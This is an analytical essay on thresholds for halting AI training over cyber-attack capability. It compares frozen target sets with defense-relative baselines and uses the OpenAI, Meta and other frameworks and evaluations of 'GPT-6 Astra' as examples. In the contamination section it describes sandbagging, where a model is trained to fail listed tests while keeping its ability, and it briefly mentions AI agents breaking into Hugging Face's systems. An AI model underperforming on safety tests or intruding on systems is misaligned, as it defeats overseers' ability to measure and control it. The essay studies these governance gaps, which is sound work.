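# Absolute and defense-relative thresholds for halting AI training over cyber capability

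## What a cyber halt threshold is and why it needs a baseline

A halt threshold is a stated level of AI capability at which training or further development of a model must stop. In cybersecurity, the relevant capability is how well the model can break into computer systems, either on its own or when an attacker uses it. The companies that build the most capable models already publish frameworks that commit them to take steps once a model can do serious harm. Many of those steps are precautions that fall short of a halt, such as stricter security around the model or limits on who may use it.

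Halting training over cyber capability became a practical question on September 1, 2026, when OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest cyber level in the company's framework. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, British prime minister Andy Burnham wants an urgent international agreement on AI risk and plans to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda in 2027.

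### How a halt rule works

A halt rule names a capability and sets a level for it. A test result showing that the model has reached that level is the trigger, and it puts the halt into effect. The rule also includes a release condition, which states what the developer must show before work resumes.

The trigger is seldom a single score. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its February 2026 report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, recommends that developers weigh several evaluations together, since one test rarely settles whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold. The evaluations range from short hacking puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must break into. In practice, the trigger is a finding that a person or committee makes on mixed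 evidence, so a serious halt rule has to state whose finding counts. Developers often run these tests before adding safeguards, because they want to know the most the model can do and refusals would hide much of that.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a halt rule in one table row. If a model can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard. On a literal reading of the row, OpenAI can lift the halt by writing the standard down, even if the model is no less capable. Elsewhere, the document requires working safeguards during the development of such a model, which is a much stronger rule. An outside inspector would want to know which text governs.

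Many cyber thresholds trigger a response milder than a halt, and some trigger no definite response. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that thresholds are meaningful only when they are connected to actual decisions, such as halting development.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a flaw that the model found in a widely used open-source database system. The flaw allowed memory corruption, meaning an outsider could make the program overwrite parts of its own working memory. It was a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. GPT-6 Astra then wrote an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Anyone able to reach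 a vulnerable server over the network could use the exploit to run commands on the machine and read the data available to the database. The latest release had the flaw too, so even fully updated servers were vulnerable.

Irregular is disclosing the flaw to the software's maintainers and has withheld the technical details because vulnerable copies may still be running. Normally, the maintainers then write and publish a patch, a corrected piece of software, which every operator has to install. Publishing the patch doesn't protect a system until it is installed, and it gives attackers a good hint about where the flaw was. The useful measure is therefore patch time, which runs from a defender's discovery of a flaw to the installation of the fix on the systems that matter.

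Until then the defender can fall back on detection. A database server rarely has a reason to launch operating-system commands, so monitoring software or an analyst may notice when it does and cut the machine off before the intruder gets further. Detection can therefore stop an attack through a flaw that defenders haven't patched or don't know about.

A hardened target is a system that its owner has configured and updated to resist attack. In this case the owner might have kept the database off the open internet, given it few privileges and assigned a team to watch its logs. Updates would not have helped against this zero-day, but the other measures might have contained it. There is no agreed standard for what counts as hardened, which causes much of the trouble with cyber thresholds.

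### Four types of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four ways of setting a threshold:

- A capability threshold names something the model can do that could enable harm, such as finding zero-days without human help.
- A risk threshold sets an unacceptable level of risk, in terms of how likely a harm is or how severe it would be.
- An outcome threshold starts from a specific threat scenario and asks how far the model helps to bring it about. Meta, for example, uses the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice.
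- A compute threshold uses the amount of computation spent on training as a stand-in for capability.

Each type of threshold has drawbacks. Computation is the easiest to measure, but a model that took more of it to train is not always more dangerous. Risk thresholds address what people care about, but they depend on estimates of future harm that nobody can make reliably. Outcome scenarios are hard to define and to test realistically. Capability thresholds are a compromise between ease of measurement and relevance to harm, and the Forum reports that developers use them more than any other type for cyber risk. It also suggests using a compute threshold to pick out the models worth examining and a comparison with a reference model to determine whether a new one is materially more capable.

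A limit on computation can stop a training run before the model gains a dangerous ability. A capability threshold can be triggered only after some version of the model has that ability, so whoever enforces the halt must also deal with that version. The advantage of a capability threshold is that it is defined by attacks on systems, which are the source of the danger, but someone then has to specify which systems count.

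### What "hardened" leaves out

Whether a model "can break into well-protected systems" depends on which systems are meant and on what date. A test's baseline is the state of the targets, tools and defenses against which it measures a capability. Without a baseline, two honest testers can examine the same model and reach opposite findings.

Something close to this happened with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reached its finding partly because the model had broken a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware. The model solved 86, but none in the most difficult class, and Irregular concluded that its abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". In December, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).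 The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

These results are compatible because "hardened" referred to a browser and an operating system in one test, a class of targets that Irregular did not define in another, and an office network in the last. A halt rule that used the word without a baseline would have let each party pick the result it preferred.

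Zero Energy also shows how much detail a baseline needs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network's patches dated from before September 2026. Its machines had automated protection, but no human or AI security team responded to the attack. The builders had switched off a set of Windows protections that worked badly in the simulation. A router configuration error let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than the institute had intended. The network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten equipment most companies own.

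Some of these conditions made the attack easier than it would be in real life, and others made it harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defense agency, noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today. If a treaty had set its halt threshold at "able to compromise a hardened enterprise network", the December result would arguably have triggered it. If the drafters had added "with a staffed security team", the result would not have shown whether the threshold had been met.

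The test also needs to specify the attacker's resources. Help Net Security reported that the median successful run cost \$168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and \$429 for GPT-6 Astra, and the institute thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. A spending cap of \$100 a run would have turned at least half of those successes into failures, with no change in either model.

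OpenAI's table of thresholds includes dated baselines for some risks but not for cyber. It measures help with known biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021, and AI's contribution to its own research against the position in 2024. The cyber row may lack a date partly because there is little agreement on what to date. The Frontier Model Forum finds "limited consensus" on what counts as a security best practice, and notes that the landscape keeps changing as old flaws are patched and new ones appear.

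Jackson and colleagues also object that many frameworks measure what a new model adds to existing AI models, rather than to human skill and ordinary software. If each model is only a little better than the last, no single comparison shows a large increase, even when the total increase is very large. They fear that developers will gradually come to treat an intolerable risk as normal. A baseline fixed to a particular year guards against this, unlike one that moves with the market. The same worry arises when the baseline moves with defenses.

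### Two formulations

There are two main ways to supply the missing baseline. Under an absolute threshold, training stops if the model can break into a specified set of systems, configured, patched and defended as they were on a stated date. Under a defense-relative threshold, training stops if the model can break through the defenses that exist at the time of the test, with whatever tools defenders then have, including AI.

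The two kinds of threshold can give different results when defenses change but the model does not. Suppose a model's only notable ability is finding and exploiting flaws like the one in the database. If an absolute threshold is measured against the software of December 2026, the model crosses it and will still cross it in 2028, even if every server has the fix by then. To cross a defense-relative threshold in 2028, the model would have to defeat the defenses of that year, and exploiting the old flaw would no longer count. A model can also move from below a defense-relative threshold to above it without further training if defenders let their systems decay.

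Much of the appeal of a defense-relative threshold is that it closely tracks actual harm, which depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how hard or costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. A model that can defeat only obsolete networks is a poor reason to halt research. An absolute threshold has the more modest advantage of consistency, since the same model, tested in the same way, should get the same result regardless of who runs the test or in what year.

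A defense-relative threshold can work as a halt threshold only if it stays meaningful as patching and detection improve, and if states can write it into an agreement. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and if both sides gain at about the same pace, the threshold may never be crossed, however capable the models become. That might mean that the world has stayed safe, or that the rule no longer constrains anyone. An agreement also needs wording that would lead two governments that distrust each other to reach the same finding from the same test. But what defenders can withstand differs between a large bank and a small hospital, and a government may be unwilling to show a rival how well either would hold up.

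## Thresholds fixed against a dated set of targets

An absolute threshold has to specify a set of targets, the date on which its drafters froze the set, the resources the model may use and the success rate at which training stops. Suppose there are *n* targets, frozen at date *t₀*, and the model has probability *pᵢ* of breaking target *i* within its allowed budget. The model's score is the average:

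*S* = (*p₁* + *p₂* + … + *pₙ*) / *n*

Training halts if *S* reaches a stated value. The formula does not include the test date, so a model that scores 60% in 2026 should score 60% again in 2030 if the testers keep the targets and budget unchanged.

Testers have to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs, and a few runs give only a rough estimate. If a rule halts training when a model succeeds in at least five of ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 40% will trigger the halt in more than a third of tests, and one with a true rate of 60% will avoid it in about one test in six. The rule therefore also has to fix the number of runs and forbid developers from repeating the test until they get a score below the threshold.

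### Benchmarks, simulated networks and named software

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, is the easiest target set to freeze. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and Edge. The model receives the patch for each flaw and must work out an attack from it. Scoring follows a ladder of 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code on the machine. Automated checks use fresh random values each time, so a model can't pass by repeating an answer it has seen.

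Lee and Brumley pinned the supporting software to the date of the original experiment, because changes in such components had made earlier benchmarks hard to rebuild. They also limited each attempt to 300 turns, a turn being one round of thinking plus one use of a tool, because a limit in dollars or hours would have penalized models with expensive or slow providers. A halt threshold that has to last for years would need the same precautions, since prices and speeds change quickly.

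A simulated network tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, which a list of separate flaws can't show. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network is the hardest public example. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated infrastructure fault. Even 12 successes in 12 runs leave some doubt about the true success rate, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still complete every run in about one of every twenty 12-run tests.

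The institute plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test models starting both outside the network and inside it. These changes will improve the test, but they will also make it a different test, so a halt threshold based on the December 2026 network would require someone to keep that version running, including its configuration error.

The remaining option is to name particular releases of a browser, an operating system and other software, with their settings, and test whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in them that nobody had reported at *t₀*. This test comes closest to measuring the ability that worries governments, but it is also the hardest to keep fixed. Researchers keep publishing flaws in the old releases, and later models learn about those flaws in training, so the test gradually comes to measure memory instead of discovery.

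### OpenAI's Critical level, word by word

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains none of these target sets. A model can meet its Critical cyber level in either of two ways. It can find zero-days and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on "hardened targets" when someone gives it only a broad goal. Most of the terms leave something for the company to decide:

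- "Many" has no number attached.
- "Critical systems" could mean power stations and hospitals, or any software that a great many people depend on. The column describing the harm mentions military and industrial systems, which suggests the narrower meaning.
- "Of all severity levels", the phrase that describes the exploits, literally includes trivial ones. OpenAI presumably meant everything up to the most severe.
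- "Without human intervention" is strict. When OpenAI summarized the level in its September announcement, it wrote "without a person guiding each step", which would let a person guide some of them.
- "Tool-augmented", which describes the model, has an implied date. Elsewhere the framework tells testers to use the best supporting software currently available, so the attacker's side of the test moves forward with the market.

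The term "hardened" has no date. The 2021 date in the High level for biology fixes what a novice attacker could do without the model. It doesn't fix the state of the defenses, and it hardly needs to, because human bodies change very slowly. Software is updated monthly, so a cyber threshold needs a second date for the targets.

A threshold with undated targets becomes harder to reach as defenses improve, though it looks absolute because it describes a fixed feat and never mentions defenses. Suppose training must halt when a model can break half of 50 important systems, and a model can break 30 of them in January. By December, the owners have fixed the relevant flaws in ten of those 30. The same model can now break only 20, fewer than the 25 required, so under the same wording only a more capable model would trigger the halt.

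Firefox shows how much the meaning of "hardened" can shift within a year. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, who described the browser as already among the most hardened codebases in the world at the start of 2026. Several generations of AI models then helped harden it further, so a hardened browser was a tougher target in November than in January. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work and also rated Critical, still found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, classed as high severity. The shift in meaning did not affect the rating, because the models improved faster than the browser did. If defenses had improved faster than the models, OpenAI could have rated a model as capable as Astra below Critical under the same text.

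The High cyber level, one step below Critical, refers explicitly to present conditions. It covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and its stated rationale cites the "current" balance between offense and defense. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 text, called the High level "pretty vague" and the Critical level "extremely high". Less than a year and a half later, OpenAI had a model that met the Critical level.

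Other developers share this problem with OpenAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition behind them. California can fine a large developer up to \$1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A developer accused of ignoring its cyber threshold could, for example, dispute the meaning of "hardened".

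The release condition does not depend on outside defenses. The halt would continue until OpenAI had specified its safeguards, even if every hospital and utility patched every known flaw tomorrow, and would then end even if the hospitals were as exposed as before. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a developer controls its own safeguards and has little control over anyone else's patching. But it is odd to combine this condition with a capability threshold for starting the halt that rises as the world's defenses improve.

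OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it didn't. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised an approach that would go beyond the existing text. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues, and mentioned a framework still in preparation. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks.) In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release.

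As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten version, so the April 2025 text is the one it applied to Astra. OpenAI's companion document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, repeats the Critical cyber wording almost exactly, again without a date, and keeps the 2021 baseline for biology.

### How OpenAI judged Astra

The public part of the process took a little under four weeks. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, based on early evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, but continued testing.

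One of the tests was ExploitBench, which Lee and Brumley published in May. At the time, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available, had the best result, reaching the top of the ladder on 18 of the 41 flaws. Among eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 reached the top, on a single flaw and only when it ran in its developer's own software. By September 1, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for Astra.

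Some of the flaws behind Astra's perfect score dated from 2024, so it might have seen the solutions in its training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI therefore built a replacement set of 20 high-severity V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra still took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with much less output. It also found and used two zero-days, although the test was only about known flaws. This is fairly good evidence that memory does not explain the original score. However, the replacement set is internal to OpenAI, so outsiders can't rerun it as they can ExploitBench, whose code is public.

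Neither set tests the ability to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, which the Critical level describes. To test this ability, OpenAI relied on expert-led assessments against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks that gave it control of the machine. In its announcement, OpenAI does not name either product or say how the testers configured them.

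The evidence in the announcement covers one browser, one operating system and one JavaScript engine. Whether these count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI made the more cautious choice by treating Astra as over the threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that OpenAI has sometimes done this when it could not show that a model was under a threshold. A less cautious company could have reported from the same results that Astra fell short, because they included no hospitals or power stations.

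The finding also halted very little training. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though Astra was not involved. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on August 28, four days before it declared Astra Critical. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. OpenAI held that the new safeguards were sufficient by then, and the sequence fits the literal text of the framework, but the main pauses began and ended before the finding that should have caused them. An agreement between states would have to specify whether training stops when a developer first suspects that a model has crossed the threshold or only when someone confirms it.

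### The case for a fixed bar

A fixed test makes models comparable. The Zero Energy network did not change between tests, so the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models must come from the models. If the institute had updated the network's defenses, the newer model could have failed either because it was weaker or because the network was stronger.

A fixed threshold also lets evaluators judge whether a model has crossed it without settling disputes about the state of defenses. Two governments can test a model against the same frozen targets without agreeing on how quickly banks install patches or revealing anything about their own networks. The drafters still have to settle which systems matter, but they do so only once, when they choose the targets and before anyone knows whose model will cross the threshold first.

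These advantages depend on everyone having the same test. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants industry-wide capability limits, measured partly by perplexity, which indicates how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The proposal is not specific to cybersecurity, but it also needs a shared test. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them any more easily than they could a vaguely worded limit.

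OpenAI's automated cyber evaluations already have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. A group of company leaders then weighs these scores with all the other evidence and makes a recommendation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that some of these tests can help rule out a new level, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. Under a strict absolute threshold, the score alone would trigger a halt, and the company would lose its discretion, including the chance to overrule a bad test.

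### Saturation, contamination and old flaws

Fixed tests quickly become saturated, meaning that models reach the maximum score and the test can no longer rank them. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking puzzles between August and November 2025. ExploitBench was out of reach for nearly every public model, but under four months later a model scored perfectly on it.

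This matters less for a halt threshold, because the test only has to separate models below the line from models above it, even if it can't rank the ones above. The speed of progress is a bigger problem. If a capability can go from rare to routine between two rounds of testing, several developers may cross the line before anyone has applied the rule to the first of them. Drafters could respond by testing models repeatedly during training and by choosing harder targets. Harder sets do exist, though they may not stay hard for long. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a larger set of exploitation tasks.

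Contamination, where a model has already seen the answers, is a worry in ordinary benchmarking because it inflates scores, which developers usually want to be high. Under a halt rule, inflated scores would stop training too early, which is disruptive but errs on the side of safety. The more dangerous possibility is that a developer, wanting a low score so that training can continue, trains the model to fail on the publicly listed targets while leaving its general ability intact. OpenAI already studies a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use.

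The best defense against both is to keep the targets secret and to choose flaws that became public after the model's training data ends, much as OpenAI did with its 20 newer ones. This works, but it gives up some of the fixed bar's advantages. A secret set requires a keeper whom all parties trust. Results from a fresh set are not strictly comparable with the old ones because the set has a new date, and replacing it on a schedule reopens the argument over which targets to include.

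The most serious objection is that a fixed threshold eventually halts training over flaws that everyone has repaired. Mozilla has already released fixes for many of the 81 Firefox flaws. If the target set included the older version of the browser, those flaws would still count toward the threshold for as long as it stood. The halt would also hurt defenders. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber by training Astra further, so a strict halt at Astra's level would have prevented the training of a model that helped find and fix the Firefox flaws.

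Supporters of a fixed bar can argue that the old flaws serve only to measure skill, and that a model that can break the 2026 version of a heavily protected browser can probably do something similar to the 2027 version. Astra's results support this, since its success on the older V8 flaws carried over to newer ones and to flaws that nobody knew about. But the older set was at most about two years out of date. The inference weakens as the gap grows, because later models will have been trained on more material about the old flaws and defenders may have removed whole classes of weakness. By 2031, a cheap model might cross a threshold set in 2026 and endanger only machines that nobody had updated for five years. Whether that would justify a halt depends on how many such machines remained in use and what they controlled, and a frozen target set doesn't measure either.

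## Thresholds tied to what defenders can withstand

A defense-relative threshold replaces the frozen targets with the defenses that exist on the day of the test. That settles the date, but "what defenders can withstand" still has at least four meanings. Training could stop when a model can:

- defeat a network that follows current best practice;
- find and exploit flaws before defenders find and fix them;
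- make attack cheap compared with defense;
- cause more than a set amount of damage, even after defenders have done what they can.

These meanings need different tests, and a model can cross one threshold while staying below another. Each also leaves open whose defenses count, and defenses vary widely even among organizations running systems that people's lives can depend on. A large cloud company employs full-time security engineers and controls most of its own software, while a rural hospital may have two people looking after all its computers and may have to wait for equipment makers to approve updates.

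### Best practice

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) contains the clearest example of a best-practice threshold. Its first cyber outcome, Cyber 1, was the automated takeover of a "best-practice-protected" corporate network. Its examples of best practice were full patching and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Meta committed to "stop development" of any model that would uniquely enable such an attack if the company could not reduce the risk.

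Full patching means having the latest patches, so this threshold moves with defenses even though it never mentions a date. To test it, evaluators would build a network *N(t)* to the standard of the test date *t* and give the model a fixed budget. Training would halt if:

Pr(model takes over *N(t)* within budget) ≥ *q*

Here *q* is the success rate that the rule's drafters chose. The formula differs from an absolute threshold only in using *t* instead of the fixed *t₀*, but this means someone has to decide again at every test what *N(t)* contains. The Frontier Model Forum found little agreement on best practice and suggests that developers may need to agree on what "state of the art" security means. It also expects some of today's advanced capabilities to become ordinary defensive practice. For instance, if companies routinely check their code with an AI model before releasing it, a network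 running software that wasn't checked this way will no longer follow best practice.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the document, changed the wording. Its Cyber 1 threshold covers attacks that cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The victim's security need only be "typical for that class of environment", and the attack must take significantly less money or time than it would without frontier AI. Typical security is usually weaker than best practice, so a model can cross this threshold sooner. Typical security is also easier to establish, because researchers can survey what hospitals or banks do.

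However, the new document uses two standards of defense. The capabilities it lists for Cyber 1 include breaking into "hardened" enterprise networks without triggering detections, but its tests use networks with "standard defenses". A typical hospital network might not meet either standard.

The tests begin with simple puzzles and single vulnerable machines. A model moves on to harder tests if it scores at least 75% in any category, where the score is the probability of solving a challenge at least once in ten attempts. This bar is low, since a model that solves each challenge in a category 13% of the time on a single attempt will reach it. Meta provisionally rates any model that reaches the bar as High, which blocks the planned release until the harder tests are complete.

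In one of those harder tests, the model must take over a simulated corporate network of several machines. It keeps its High rating if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts without setting off any alert. These examples determine whether Meta may release a model. Meta restricts development only at the Critical level, for which it gives no separate cyber test.

The condition about alerts suits the cloud company, where someone would probably respond quickly. At the hospital, an alert that arrives overnight may go unread until Monday. The test counts an attack that sets off alerts as a failure even if it would succeed at the hospital, so the test can underestimate the danger there.

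### Time

Cyber 2 in the 2025 framework covered automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software "before defenders can find and patch them". Let *A* be the time the model needs to find a flaw and build a working exploit, *D* the time a defender needs to find the same flaw, and *P* the patch time. If both sides start looking on the same day, the model wins when:

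*A* < *D* + *P*

Evaluators can time *A* directly. *D* is harder to measure because, if the model finds a flaw first, nobody knows when a defender would have found it. Evaluators could estimate *D* from how long similar flaws lasted in the past, but most of that history comes from defenders who had no AI. They could also run a defender alongside the attacker, but the result would depend on which defender they chose.

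*P* differs greatly from one operator to the next. Suppose the model needs ten days to build an exploit and the software's maintainers find the flaw after five. The cloud company takes two days to install the fix and is safe from day seven. The hospital takes 90 days and is exposed from day ten to day 95. The same model therefore crosses a time threshold written for hospitals but not one written for cloud companies.

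Meta dropped the phrase about defenders from the second version. Cyber 2 now covers flaws in popular software that human expert teams would take a month or more, on average, to find. To reach this threshold, a model must find and exploit such flaws for much less money or time than would be feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". The one-month figure was already in the 2025 text, but the main comparison is now between the model and human experts. Faster patching no longer keeps a model below the threshold, although defenders can still make the remaining flaws harder to find. The corresponding test requires working code that exploits a critical flaw in a popular code base, with no time limit.

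This version is easier to apply than the old text, which compared the model's costs with black-market prices. Those prices would probably fall as criminals adopted AI, so each new model would have had to be cheaper still to count. The new version avoids this problem by using a world without frontier AI as a fixed baseline. But the comparison will get harder to make every year, since soon few expert teams will work without AI. Anyone who wants to use it in 2030 will need good records of how long such work took without AI.

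### Cost

The idea of comparing the costs of attack and defense comes from the study of war. In a 1998 article, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?*, the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as a ratio. They divided the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the defender's forces. For a computer network the equivalent would be:

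*R* = *C_A* / *C_D*

*C_A* is the cost of breaking in and *C_D* is the cost of the defense the attacker has to beat. A low *R* favors attack, so training would halt if a model pushed *R* below a stated limit. Testers would work out both costs for the same operation, once with the model available to both sides and once without it.

A dangerous change can leave the ratio the same. Suppose that breaking into a regional water company costs \$1 million and that the company spends \$2 million on defense, so *R* is 0.5. A new model then cuts these costs to \$100,000 and \$200,000. *R* is still 0.5, so no halt is triggered. But if a successful attacker can expect a ransom of \$500,000, an attack that would have lost \$500,000 now makes a profit of \$400,000.

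*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) avoids this problem by including what each side stands to gain. It compares the value of the attack minus its cost with the value of the defense minus its cost. The resulting balance applies only to a particular pair of opponents with particular skills and technologies.

Her main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. In a policy brief drawn from the article, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran. It set the program back by less than three months. The defense had the advantage on cost, but the attack went ahead because both sides valued the nuclear program at far more than they were spending on it. A threshold based only on *R* would have missed the danger.

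Skilled labor made up most of the cost for both attackers and defenders. If AI can now do much of that labor, the 2017 figures are a poor estimate of today's costs. But the attackers' largest expense was intelligence about how the centrifuges worked, and AI may reduce that cost less because much of the information was not on any computer.

At least one developer has used a cost threshold. Jackson and colleagues report that Magic, which builds AI for writing software, set its critical level partly at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. This threshold is unusually clear, but it counts only the attacker's costs. In the water company example, the model would cross it without changing *R*. Magic's threshold arguably gives the better answer there, because the attack has become profitable. It would give a worse answer if defense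 became a hundred times cheaper over the same period.

The cloud company and the hospital face different costs because they differ in skill. Glaser and Kaufmann assumed that both sides use their resources as well as they can, which excludes bad management from the calculation. Slayton includes it, arguing that failures of cyber defense have largely been failures of management. The two methods could give very different answers for the hospital, since Glaser and Kaufmann's uses the defense a competent hospital could buy, while Slayton's uses the defense the hospital has. A halt threshold meant to protect patients should use the defense the hospital has, although developers could object to halting their training because of other people's neglect.

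### Net harm

The last meaning looks past the contest between attacker and defender to the damage. Training halts if a model would raise expected harm by more than a stated limit:

*H*(with the model) − *H*(without it) > limit

In a simple version, *H* is the number of serious attacks a year, multiplied by the share that succeed and the average damage from a successful attack. Defenses affect both the share and the damage, since a quick response can limit the harm even after an attack succeeds.

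Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a defense-relative threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in January 2026 the company's cyber level applied to a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The wording doesn't mention defenders, but any sound estimate of expected harm has to account for them.

A threshold defined this way can catch a danger that the others miss. Suppose there are 1,000 serious attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs \$5 million, for a total of \$100 million. A new model then helps many more people attack, and the number of attacks rises to 20,000. Defenders also use AI and stop all but 0.5% of them. Each attack is now a quarter as likely to succeed, but 100 succeed instead of 20, and the total cost rises to \$500 million. The Forum lists a related question as unresolved, which is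 how to treat help spread across many novice attackers compared with help that lets one attacker carry out an enormous attack.

The limit also has to specify whether it applies to single events or to total harm over a year. Jackson and colleagues report that xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or \$1 billion in damage. A hundred separate losses of \$5 million would never meet a limit that applies to single events. A yearly limit would count them, but someone would have to separate out the harm that has nothing to do with AI.

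Tests on a simulated computer network cannot measure *H*. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating this kind of risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that feed into it. An analyst could link a model's skill at writing exploits to the chance of a break-in, and the break-in to the chance that an operator detects it in time. New evidence about one variable then updates the estimates for the others. The method usefully makes assumptions visible, but many of the starting probabilities come from expert judgment, so two rival governments could agree on the diagram and still disagree about whether the result was above the limit.

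A threshold based on net harm adds up the damage to both the cloud company and the hospital, so no one has to choose between them. If the cloud company hosts the hospital's records, the total can also include damage that spreads from one to the other. The drawback is that the total can stay the same while harm shifts from some organizations to others. For example, better security at large banks could offset more frequent shutdowns at small hospitals.

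### How the other frameworks treat defenders

Most developers combine several of these meanings or mention defenders only in passing. The wording for the first four developers in the table comes from the Frontier Model Forum's survey and dates from January 2026.

| Developer | What the model must be able to do | How defenders enter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them, beyond what public research and tools provide | They don't; the comparison is with other help available to attackers |
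| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example through new zero-day chains or "hard-to-detect" intrusions | Through detection, in one example |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | By implication, since defenses reduce harm |
| Microsoft (Critical level) | Help a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or let a well-resourced expert carry out novel and effective attacks on "hardened targets" | Through the hardened targets, for expert attackers only |
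| Meta (second version, Cyber 1) | Contribute substantially to an attack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, at much lower cost or in much less time | Through security that is typical for the victim's class |

Amazon's threshold changes with the quality of public hacking tools, not with the strength of defenses. As those tools improve, a model has to do more to provide material help beyond them, so the threshold can rise even when hospitals are no better protected. Terms like "effective" and "hard-to-detect" do depend on the defender, but they don't specify which one. The cloud company may easily detect an intrusion that the hospital would struggle to notice.

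### The best, the typical or the weakest defender

A rule could deal with this by measuring the model against the best defender, a typical one or the weakest operator of something critical.

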